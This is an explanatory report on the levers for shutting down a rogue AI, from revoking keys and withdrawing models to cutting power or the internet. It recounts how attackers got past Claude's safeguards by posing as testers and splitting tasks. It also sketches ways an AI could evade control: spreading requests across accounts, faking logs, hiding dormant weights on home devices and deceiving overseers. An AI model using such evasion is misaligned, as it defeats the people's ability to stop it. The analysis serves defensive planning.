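Cleaning up infected machines costs providers money but mostly benefits strangers whom those machines would otherwise attack. In the study by Çetin and colleagues, about half of the quarantined customers called the provider's help desk, compared with 3 of the 40 who received only an email. In the earlier stage of that study, 18 of the 97 quarantined customers said they couldn't work, and five threatened to cancel their contracts. Noroozian also notes in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* that quarantine works but is costly, though many of the infected devices are the providers' own routers, which they may be able to fix remotely.

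Criminals may value a home connection more than its provider does. Nokia reports that criminals pay up to $95 to rent one American home internet address for two weeks, and compares this with what a provider earns from a subscriber. Van Eeten and colleagues describe a proposal to make providers liable for infected machines and charge them damages if they respond too slowly to requests to remove those machines. Liability would give providers a reason to act, but they might also disconnect innocent customers to protect themselves.

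Providers have a stronger incentive to act when an infection disrupts their own service. Krebs on Security (2025) reported in October that most of the Aisuru botnet's attack traffic was coming from devices on American networks such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon. A security engineer quoted in SC Media's *US ISP-hosted IoT devices fuel Aisuru DDoS botnet* saw 500 gigabits of attack traffic from Comcast's network alone and warned that this much outgoing traffic would slow other services for Comcast's customers. A rogue AI that produced little traffic would not cause this disruption, so providers might need payment or a legal duty before they would look for it.

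Privacy law limits how internet access providers could look for a rogue AI. American federal law generally forbids them to intercept the content of communications, except as necessary to protect their own service or property. They can voluntarily give customer records to the government if they believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. That might cover an AI attacking a hospital, but it would be harder to apply to one only renting servers. EU rules let providers block traffic to protect the security of their networks, but only for as long as necessary. Searching every customer's records for a hidden AI would be harder to justify than acting on a list of known servers.

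Cooperation also depends on the relationship between providers and their government. Finland's main providers have worked with the telecom regulator and national computer emergency team since 2005, and Asghari and colleagues note that the country's infection rates have stayed low for years. Finland's wealth and low piracy may also have helped.

Some countries have less reason to act because the victims are mostly abroad. Lumen attributes about half of the malicious proxy botnets it tracks to Chinese operators, and says that most of the Chinese services forbid customers to use addresses in mainland China. The G3Proxy network had most of its command servers in the United States, then moved all of them to Chinese networks about a month after the action against IPIDEA. Access providers elsewhere can still block their customers' devices from contacting those servers without China's help.

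## What cloud companies and AI developers can switch off

A company that rents a machine or a model to a rogue AI can stop the AI from running there, not just cut off its connection as an access provider can. The company can revoke a credential, suspend an account, stop a rented machine or withdraw a model from every customer. It can usually act without a court order, because its contracts let it refuse service to customers who break its rules.

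| Action | Who can take it | Evidence needed | Time to take effect | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke a credential | The company that issued it, or the account's owner | Suspicion | Usually minutes, but temporary tokens can last for hours | Other credentials, and anything already copied |
| Suspend an account | The cloud company or model provider | A breach of its terms, in its own judgement | Minutes, often after days of investigation | Other accounts, and software running elsewhere |
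| Stop a rented machine | The customer or the cloud company | The same, or a court order | Minutes | Stored files, and copies on other machines |
| Withdraw a hosted model | The developer, or a government that can compel it | None for the developer; legal grounds for a government | Hours | Agents that can switch to another model |

### Revoking a credential

A program that uses a hosted model sends a key with each request to identify its account. Once someone revokes the key, the provider refuses further requests that use it. The account's owner needs no proof to revoke a key, but doing so also breaks any legitimate program that uses the same one. Revoking keys is a standard early step after an intrusion, and Hugging Face did so in July 2026.

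Cloud accounts are harder to secure this way. Many services exchange a permanent key for temporary tokens, which may keep working for hours after the key is cancelled unless someone cancels them separately. An intruder may also have used the key to create more keys, so defenders have to trace everything the intruder did with it.

Some malware already depends on keys to hosted models. In November 2025 Google reported the first families it had seen that call a language model while they run. One, PromptFlux, asked a model to rewrite its code so that security software would not recognise it. The Record reported that PromptFlux still seemed to be in testing when Google moved to disrupt it. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* points out that such programs lose their abilities if the provider revokes the keys inside them.

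The keys also help defenders find the malware. For *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, and found more than 7,000 that contained over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key inside by mistake. By also searching for instructions written to a model, the researchers discovered MalTerminal, which may be the earliest malware of this kind.

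A careful operator can make revocation much less effective by using many keys. In 2025, hackers from the Russian group APT28 sent the LameHug program to Ukrainian officials. Cato Networks (2025) estimated that the program had about 270 access tokens for Hugging Face's hosting service, so defenders would have had to revoke them all to cut off its access.

Microsoft found a program called SesameOp in July 2025. According to Decipher's *Google* (2025), it used one of OpenAI's services to store and relay its operators' commands, and an investigation by the two companies led to its key being disabled. The account had made little other use of OpenAI's services and had not used its models, so the case shows that revoking a key can close a command channel, but not how losing its model would affect an AI agent.

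A rogue AI might easily replace revoked keys. Attackers get access to models through leaked keys, public services that require no key, and privately run model servers left open to the internet, according to Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*. A service without keys has nothing to revoke, so its operator would have to notice the AI and block it some other way. Stolen access to ordinary cloud machines is also common. In Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* (2025), weak or missing credentials accounted for 47.1 percent of the cloud incidents analysed from the first half of 2025.

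### How Anthropic stopped an AI-run espionage campaign

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) observes that even malicious operators tend to use hosted models, which are convenient and more capable, and that the provider records which account made each request. Suspending an account disables all its keys at once.

Anthropic used those accounts to shut down a large espionage campaign. According to its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 companies and government agencies and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, making perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

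The hackers had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They had also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. These tactics got them past Anthropic's safeguards for a while, but the attack went on long enough for Anthropic to detect it. The company then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims and the authorities.

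In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took two to six hours to break into a database, copy its contents and sort them by intelligence value, and a human then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. At that rate, a single agent could have finished roughly 40 to 120 such jobs during the ten-day investigation. The actual number was probably much lower, because the agent would have needed that many databases within reach and Anthropic was banning accounts throughout. Banning each account as soon as it is found limits the damage but warns whoever controls the others. Waiting until investigators have found them all lets the attack continue.

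The bans could not undo everything. Anthropic found signs that the hackers had already passed their access to victims' networks to other teams. The hackers also kept their own software, which consisted mostly of publicly available hacking tools connected to Claude, so they could presumably have connected it to another company's model.

At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate Anthropic noted no human team could match. A rogue AI could avoid standing out this way by slowing down and spreading its requests over many accounts.

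### Stopping a rented machine

Most rented computers are virtual machines, which are programs that imitate a computer and share a physical one with other customers' machines. The cloud company controls the software that runs them, so it can pause or delete any virtual machine. Even an AI with complete control of its virtual machine couldn't prevent this.

The company can also cut the machine's network connection and save the contents of its disk and memory before shutting it down. The saved data might reveal the AI's instructions, its other credentials and the addresses of other copies of the AI. If the company switches the machine off first, it loses whatever was only in memory. Stopping one machine may achieve little if the customer's account automatically starts replacements, so the company would normally have to suspend the account as well.

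Deciding to shut down a customer's machines usually takes much longer than shutting them down. Cloud companies receive many complaints about customers whose machines have been hacked, and they often forward the complaint and give the customer time to fix the problem. That is reasonable when the customer is a victim, but it gives a rogue AI using a false name both warning and time to move.

### Checking who the customer is

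In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. A company would have to collect each customer's name, address, contact details and means of payment, and find out who really owned the account. Its foreign resellers would have to do the same. The company would also have to report foreign customers who used its machines to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

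The Biden administration left office a year later without finalising the rule, and President Trump revoked the order that authorised the part about AI training. The identity checks rest on a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could still finalise them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a related bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

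Even a strict identity check has gaps. A cloud company may know its reseller but not the reseller's customers. A stolen account has already passed the check, and a shell company can present genuine registration papers that don't show who controls it. The 2024 proposal was aimed at foreigners, so an AI that used an American's identity might avoid the full check.

Each of these methods still creates a problem for the AI. The reseller keeps records, the owner of a stolen account eventually sees the bill, and a shell company usually needs a person to register or represent it. Identity checks would also help defenders who had found one account to search for others with the same owner, payment method or documents. A rogue AI that passed the check when it opened an account could therefore still lose several accounts later.

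### Hosts that ignore complaints

Some hosting companies make a business of protecting criminal customers. Aeza, based in St Petersburg, rented servers to ransomware groups and to the operators of password stealers such as Lumma. The US Treasury sanctioned Aeza in July 2025, barring Americans from doing business with it.

Within weeks Aeza was moving its IP addresses to a network registered to Hypercore, a British company. In November the Treasury sanctioned Hypercore as a front for Aeza, along with Serbian and Uzbek companies that it said had helped Aeza evade the first sanctions. The government took four months to answer a change that took Aeza weeks, although it already knew whom it was pursuing.

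Such a host would suit a light agent better than a large model, because few of these companies are likely to have racks of expensive AI chips. Defenders could also ask carriers to disconnect the host, as two carriers did with McColo. The host's owners might switch off the AI themselves if they came to see it as a danger to their business.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Withdrawing a hosted model stops every agent that depends on it, including agents nobody has found. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, the clearest case so far of a state shutting off models through their developer.

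Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

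The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 the next morning, about seven hours after the order arrived.

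Restoring access took far longer. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

The two sides disagreed about whether the order was necessary. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A White House official called the order a last resort after hours of pleading with the company, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

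The case shows that a government can get a model withdrawn within hours if the developer obeys. Neither model was resisting, though, and no agent had been preparing for the shutdown. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so an agent able to change models could have switched to one of them. Withdrawing a model from customers also leaves its weights on the developer's servers, where a rogue deployment inside the company could keep using them.

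Export rules are also poorly suited to a rogue AI. They let the department impose a licence requirement immediately by letter, without the public consultation a new regulation normally requires, but they were designed for goods and information sent to foreigners. Rozenshtein explains that when customers use a hosted model, the weights never leave the developer's servers, and it is far from clear that remote use counts as an export.

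The order led to a complete shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. If developers start checking nationality, a similar order would leave a model available to Americans and to any rogue agent using an American's account. An order meant to stop a rogue agent would require the developer to stop serving the model to everyone.

The shutdown also took useful tools from defenders. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that security teams in allied countries lost access. Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. During a real incident, a government might want an order that stops customers' agents but lets security staff keep using the model.

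Switching off models may also drive customers to ones that nobody can switch off. A technology industry source told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that foreign customers would hesitate to rely on American AI if they thought Washington could disable it. Lawfare reported that a leading Japanese lab advertised its model as free of that risk, and that the American contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models.

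Members of Congress have since proposed more specific powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in late July, would let the government's cybersecurity agency order leading developers to add ways to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, according to CyberScoop. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two more bills from September. One would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for controlling AI agents.

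Hoefer (2026) argues in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the more important gap is the lack of a published standard for when the government should restrict a model. One possible test is whether the model gives an adversary something unavailable elsewhere. A broader test would cover any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. The first test would rarely justify a withdrawal, but the government might not be able to prove that a model met it until too late. For a rogue AI, a more useful test than either seems to be whether the AI depends on this particular model, since withdrawing a model it can easily replace mainly hurts other customers.

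### Why open weights remove the developer's switch

A developer cannot switch off copies of its model that others run from published or stolen weights, because those copies run without contacting the developer. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

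Whoever controls the hardware can still stop the copy, including the cloud company if the AI rents its machines. Many people also use open-weight models through hosting services, which can revoke keys and suspend accounts just as the developer of a closed model can. LameHug used an open-weight model through one of these services. The model had 32 billion parameters, so its uncompressed weights would take up about 64 gigabytes and fit on a single H100 chip. An operator who lost all 270 access tokens could have rented a machine with one of these chips and run the same model on it.

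The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best commercial ones. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it found that one of them, Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws as Fable and write the same demonstration. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model could also write the demonstration, so the test was easy and is weak evidence about the gap on harder work. Still, with a gap of months, withdrawing the best closed model would make a rogue AI less capable but might not stop it. Smaller models remain much weaker. In *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026), a small model on ordinary hardware ran an attack program without any cloud service but completed only 10.9 percent of its tasks.

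Governments could try to limit which weights developers publish. A critic quoted by Tech Policy Press objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would mainly affect law-abiding users. The article still favours restricting dangerous models, and a restriction would be most useful before publication. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) also considers models that would run only on particular hardware, which would make a leaked copy harder to use. The paper puts this idea in its lowest category of technical readiness, for methods that lack even a working prototype.

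### Whether providers should have to look

All these powers except withdrawing a model require someone to find the AI first. Often only a provider could do this, but providers have little commercial reason to investigate paying customers. This is the main argument for a legal duty to monitor. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but argues that governments should recognise that the companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act. Some companies already monitor voluntarily. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards, and says this harms its relations with customers. A legal duty would stop less careful competitors from gaining an advantage by not monitoring.

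Opponents object that such a duty would make private companies inspect their customers' work permanently. EU law already forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosting companies to monitor what they store or transmit. Barnett and colleagues support much stronger controls on AI hardware but acknowledge that these would greatly expand government authority. They also think software for monitoring what runs on AI chips may be easier to subvert than other methods.

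Monitoring also misses many attacks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested its own system for detecting sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using 40 simulated attacks and ten monitoring trials. The system missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight in every trial. Running the same monitor repeatedly would therefore help with the remaining 12 but probably not with those 20. A stricter monitor can also interfere with legitimate use. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests.

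The case for a duty is stronger for companies that host models than for those that rent out machines. A model host already processes its customers' text, so it can look for signs of a rogue agent without collecting much more data. A cloud company normally sees only how many chips a customer rents, how heavily they are used and how much data passes between them. To find out which model is running, it might have to inspect the customer's files or memory, and some customers rent machines that encrypt their memory to prevent this.

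A narrower rule could require cloud companies to verify customers who rent many AI chips and to record how long they use the chips. That might reveal a rogue AI running a large model without affecting most customers. Companies that host models could watch for agents that use little computing power. Neither measure would be likely to catch a small open-weight model running on one rented chip.

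## Shutting down data centres, power or the internet

A cloud company can stop one rented machine without disturbing its other customers, but only if someone knows which machine to stop. Defenders who know only which building or region the AI is running in would have to close a data centre, cut its electricity or try to bring down part of the internet, any of which would also stop a great deal of unrelated work.

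### Six rungs, from monitoring to the power grid

The Brown University white paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists possible responses to an out-of-control AI in order of escalation, and puts cutting the power last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who would act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the AI | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
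| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from the network and revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud company | The AI has credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on hardware the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the building | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or is compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Carriers, internet exchanges and the data centre's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested |
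| 6 | Cut the building off from the power grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the AI uses hardware abroad |

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI running on hardware that people can identify. If an AI threatened civilisation, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. A power cut would achieve little against an agent that could set itself up elsewhere before anyone could order a shutdown.

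In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data centre, which houses many companies' equipment. The licence gives the model's developer no control over the resulting agent or its hardware. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials under the firm's own billing account, so nobody has a complete list of them, and it feeds the firm false logs that show nothing wrong.

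Someone at the data centre could still unplug the machines by hand. But the operator would have a paying customer with clean logs who insisted that nothing was wrong, and it might fear a lawsuit if it shut the machines down and the accusation proved false. The scenario escalates to the most drastic measures only if the operator refuses to act.

Finding the building could also be hard. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites able to run an AI are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have trained it.

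### Why American officials could not cut the power quickly

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut off an AI's electricity if they had to stop it tomorrow. They consider a court order the realistic way to force a shutdown if the companies involved would not act voluntarily. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) points out that the AI might copy itself elsewhere while officials were obtaining the order.

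The main obstacle to cutting a data centre's power is a gap in the law. According to Heatmap News, the rules for the American grid don't cover urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or a computing facility whose activity could endanger people thousands of miles away. Utilities generally must serve their customers and usually have to give notice before cutting one off.

Officials can act much faster when a law already gives them the power. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models about seven hours after receiving an export order. Congress could create a similar emergency power over electricity, but recent proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act have focused on software. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals cover who should decide to stop an AI but neglect how to carry out the decision.

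Some authorities have sought control over data centres' electricity for another reason, to prevent blackouts. The Spokesman-Review reported that a Texas law signed in June 2025 allows power cuts to data centres and left state regulators to work out when and how. In August 2026 PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed making data centres switch to backup generators when supplies ran dangerously low, according to Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*. Even this kind of control is contentious, and federal regulators rejected a plan to give data centres more responsibility during shortages, as Kyrylenko (2026) reported in October in *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*.

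A rule like the one PJM proposed would not stop a rogue AI, because the servers would keep running on generators. During a July heatwave, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators to leave more grid power for air conditioning (Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

### What happens when the grid connection fails

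Colgan and colleagues note that backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that cut them off from the grid. Batteries typically take over at once and power the servers until diesel generators start.

Northern Virginia has one of the world's densest concentrations of data centres. On 22 July 2026, after a power line fault in Ashburn, data centres in the region briefly switched to their generators and demand on PJM's grid fell by more than three gigawatts within seconds, according to ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026). Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, put the total at 3.8 gigawatts and reported that it was the largest such event in PJM's history. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, noted a precedent in 2024.

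A data centre's backup power would also start if a utility cut the supply on purpose. Many data centres keep enough diesel to run for a day or more, which is far longer than an AI would need to copy its weights elsewhere over a fast connection. Unless defenders cut the network connections first, a power cut might do little except warn the AI.

Officials could also order the operator to turn off the generators. But an operator willing to do that could turn off the AI's servers directly, making it unnecessary to cut the grid connection. Cutting the connection therefore helps mainly when the operator refuses to cooperate, and in that case police might have to enter the building to turn off the generators anyway.

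Disconnecting large data centres can also disturb other customers' power supply. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* attributed flickering power in homes from Washington to Chicago to a data centre's disconnection from the grid operator PJM. A utility that planned a disconnection could prepare the grid for the sudden fall in demand, but this would take time. PJM is considering standards that would make data centres stay connected through brief faults. These would make the grid more stable but wouldn't give officials a way to switch off a particular building.

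### How someone might shut down the internet

If an AI had spread to too many buildings for defenders to shut down each one, they might try to stop its copies from communicating. Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines whether the United States, acting alone and at short notice, could shut down the global internet. It considers only an extreme case, in which an AI that has spread around the world, or is about to, threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government.

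One way to shut down the internet would be to disrupt its routing. The internet consists of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to their neighbours which IP addresses they can reach. If a network withdraws those announcements, other networks no longer have a route for sending traffic to it. Vermeer thinks nearly the whole internet would become unreachable if all the largest carriers, known as Tier 1 networks, withdrew their announcements at once.

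The United States would need to control most of those carriers at once, and many of them are foreign. Monitoring systems would detect the change and probably trigger automatic repairs. A capable AI might also set up its own routes through smaller networks.

Another method would target the domain name system, which translates names into IP addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Vermeer considers this the more practical option because nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others are in friendly countries (Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan). The effect would be delayed because many other servers keep copies of the records, but he expects most lookups to fail after about a day.

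Shutting down the domain name system might barely affect a rogue AI. Domain names exist mainly because people find numeric addresses hard to remember, and an AI could save the addresses it needed beforehand. Hospitals and banks would lose services that depend on domain names.

Defenders could also disconnect cables and equipment. The internet has more than a thousand exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and several hundred undersea cables, which carry over 99 percent of traffic between continents. A small number of exchanges carry a disproportionate share of traffic, and Vermeer estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20, plus key groups of undersea cables, could disrupt most internet traffic. The rest could still travel over satellites, private cables and connections within countries. He judges a complete physical shutdown impossible to carry out quickly enough to be useful.

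Each method would at best contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and coordinate that work without the internet.

### What real outages show

An accident at Facebook on 4 October 2021 showed that routing changes can take a large company's services offline. During maintenance, an engineer issued a command that disconnected the company's data centres from each other. Facebook's domain name servers could no longer reach the data centres, so they automatically withdrew their routing announcements. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours.

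The Facebook outage shows that a network's owner can take an enormous service offline almost immediately, without damaging any hardware. But the servers inside the data centres still had power, so a rogue AI on one of them could have kept working. The outage also disabled many of the tools the company's engineers would normally have used to repair it, so they had to get into secure buildings and work on the equipment there. Defenders planning to shut down a network would need ways to communicate and restore service that don't depend on it.

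A determined government can cut off most of a country from the internet. In January 2026, during mass protests, Iran imposed a nationwide shutdown, and the monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity at about 1 percent of its normal level. Some Iranians still got online through smuggled Starlink satellite terminals, which the authorities tried to jam. Iran had spent years bringing its international connections under state control. The United States has far more connections, most of them privately owned, so a similar order there would have to reach many more companies.

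Even a slow satellite link could be very useful to an AI, because messages between copies are much smaller than the weights. An incomplete shutdown would therefore slow the spread of new copies much more than it would disrupt the exchange of plans between existing ones.

### A nuclear explosion in space

Vermeer also considered destroying the AI's hardware with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would detonate nuclear weapons in space, and radiation from each explosion would interact with the atmosphere to produce a pulse. The pulse would cause a sudden high voltage in wires and other conductors on the ground, which could damage the electronics attached to them.

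The pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to produce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a building with metal walls and no windows weakens the field about tenfold, which would cut the 500 volts to 50. Data centres may have similar protection, and many modern devices have some defence against static electricity. Vermeer doubts that anyone could predict the damage without setting off a real pulse.

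Each explosion would also strongly affect too small an area. A single pulse can reach more than a million square kilometres, but it exceeds three quarters of its maximum strength over only about 100,000. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The atmosphere would need time to recover between explosions, which would give surviving copies of the AI a chance to respond.

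The electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions might do more damage to power lines than to computers inside buildings. Losing the grid would hamper an AI that depended on it, but would also harm everyone who needed electricity for water, food or medical care. If the AI had shielded hardware or backups, the attack could leave people less able to fight it. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

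Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. If defenders know where the AI is, they can cut the power to those data centres with much less harm. Otherwise, they would need so many explosions that the damage could be as bad as the threat itself.

### Chips that need a current licence

A less destructive way to reach hidden hardware would be to build chips that stop working unless someone regularly authorises them. CNAS, the national security think tank, proposed such operating licences in its 2024 report *Secure, Governable Chips*.

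In a typical design, a protected part of the chip would check a digitally signed licence that stated which chip it covered and when it expired. The chip would stop or slow down without a valid licence, so its owner would need to get a new one before the old one expired. The licensing authority could shut the chip down by declining to renew its licence, without finding the building that housed it or sending it a command.

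Hiding usually helps a rogue AI, but expiring chip licences would make it a disadvantage. An AI that stole a batch of chips would have to identify itself to the authority, perhaps under a false name, every time a licence expired. It would gain more by hijacking a legitimate company's chips, because the company would keep renewing the licences without knowing about the intruder. If defenders could not tell which chips the AI was using, they would have to let everyone's licences expire to shut it down.

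The length of the licence determines how quickly chips would shut down after renewals stopped. If licences lasted 30 days and expired on evenly spread dates, half the chips would still be running after 15 days. Daily licences would work faster, but a fault at the licensing authority could then halt hospitals' and companies' computers within a day. A thief who obtained the authority's signing key could keep stolen chips running indefinitely.

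Some of the components already exist. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can check that their internal software is genuine and prove their identity to a remote computer. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had also developed optional software for checking a chip's location. But the company has opposed kill switches, arguing that attackers could exploit them.

American legislators have focused on tracking chips. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. This could help investigators notice smuggled hardware, but it would not stop a chip from running.

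Existing chips are a further problem. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of well over ten million Nvidia H100s, and none of them needed a licence of this kind. One-thousandth of ten million H100s is 10,000, enough to run more than 700 copies of a model that needs 13 H100s. If the world's total computing power doubled every year and every new chip needed a licence, unlicensed chips would provide only an eighth of the total after three years. But a rogue AI could keep using those chips until they wore out or their owners retired them.

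### Circuit breakers and escalation

An automatic shutdown could avoid the delay of finding officials and persuading them to act. Gruetzemacher recommends this for accidents. He compares it to the circuit breakers that pause stock trading when prices fall too fast, and to those that shut down a nuclear reactor when it exceeds safe limits. These are easy to reset. He argues that a circuit breaker for AI should also fail safely, so that a broken or compromised one disconnects the AI.

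Axios reported that OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face intrusion and aims to make shutdowns fully autonomous for severe problems. Autonomous shutdown makes sense inside a company, where a false alarm might do no more than interrupt some work. An adversarial AI could be harder to catch this way, since it might learn what triggers a shutdown and avoid doing it.

Against adversaries, Gruetzemacher proposes a series of increasingly severe measures, each of which stays in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. He divides both kinds of response into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

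| Class | Against an accident | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious disruption to infrastructure | Automatic kill switches and required human approval | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1: serious restrictions | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and division of national networks | Network shutdowns and denial of computing power |
| 2: widespread shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and industrial production |

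Class 0 can include shutting down a single data centre. Gruetzemacher expects the scale to jump suddenly after that, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many. He generally opposes automatic triggers for the most severe class, since a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe.

Gruetzemacher warns that if defenders restore power or networks before they have removed the AI, they return to roughly the situation they faced before the shutdown, except that the AI has learned how they respond. He imagines an AI that divides its weights among people's home devices and goes dormant, leaving behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when it finds reports that emergency measures are ending.

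Storing the pieces would not be difficult. Split across 5,000 devices, 500 gigabytes of weights would take up 100 megabytes on each, less than many phone apps. The AI would need duplicates in case some devices were lost, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that running it across so many devices could be extremely slow. But the program might only need to reassemble the weights on one suitable machine.

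Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" until investigators have checked them. Defenders could also restore electricity while keeping networks disconnected. Replacing all the affected hardware would be safer still, but he thinks governments would be unlikely to try it unless the damage was already close to existential. Vermeer considers using specialised AI tools, which are still speculative, to hunt down the remaining copies.

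A dormant AI would probably outlast a national shutdown. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure for days could cause severe shortages as supply chains failed, and investigators have often needed months to prepare a botnet takedown. If finding the AI took that long, the shutdown would have to end long before the search was complete. A shutdown would be most useful if defenders already knew how to remove the AI and only needed to pause its activity briefly.

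### Choosing how much to switch off

Shutting down a wider area reduces the need to know exactly where the AI is, but does more harm to everyone else. Gruetzemacher's rule is that officials should use such a response only when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage from the response. If the AI is still spreading, they would have to estimate the damage it might do later, because the shutdown is meant to prevent that damage.

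Shutdowns quickly become harder to justify as they widen. Suppose, for illustration, that closing one data centre would cost $20 million and have an 80 percent chance of stopping an AI, while closing every data centre in the region would cost $2 billion and have a 90 percent chance. The regional shutdown would cost $1.98 billion more for an extra ten percentage points, so it is worth the difference only if the AI would otherwise cause more than $19.8 billion in damage. If officials think there is only a one-in-ten chance that the AI is out of control, the threshold rises to $198 billion.

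If investigators found evidence that raised that chance to one in two, the threshold would fall to about $40 billion. Starting with the single data centre is a possible compromise, but a failed attempt would warn any copies of the AI outside it.

People may hesitate to order a shutdown even when the estimates favour it. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* compares this with the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Employees and investors objected, and Altman returned within days. The comparison is imperfect because the board was removing a popular person and gave little explanation. But people with a lot to lose would also defend an AI that many businesses relied on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence as one reason a simple off switch may not be enough.

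An adversarial AI could make this hesitation worse. Colgan and colleagues warn that it might deceive or coerce the people responsible for ordering a shutdown, or falsify their monitoring to hide the emergency. They therefore argue that an adversary would try to cause several failures on the ladder at once, so simultaneous failures would not necessarily be bad luck.

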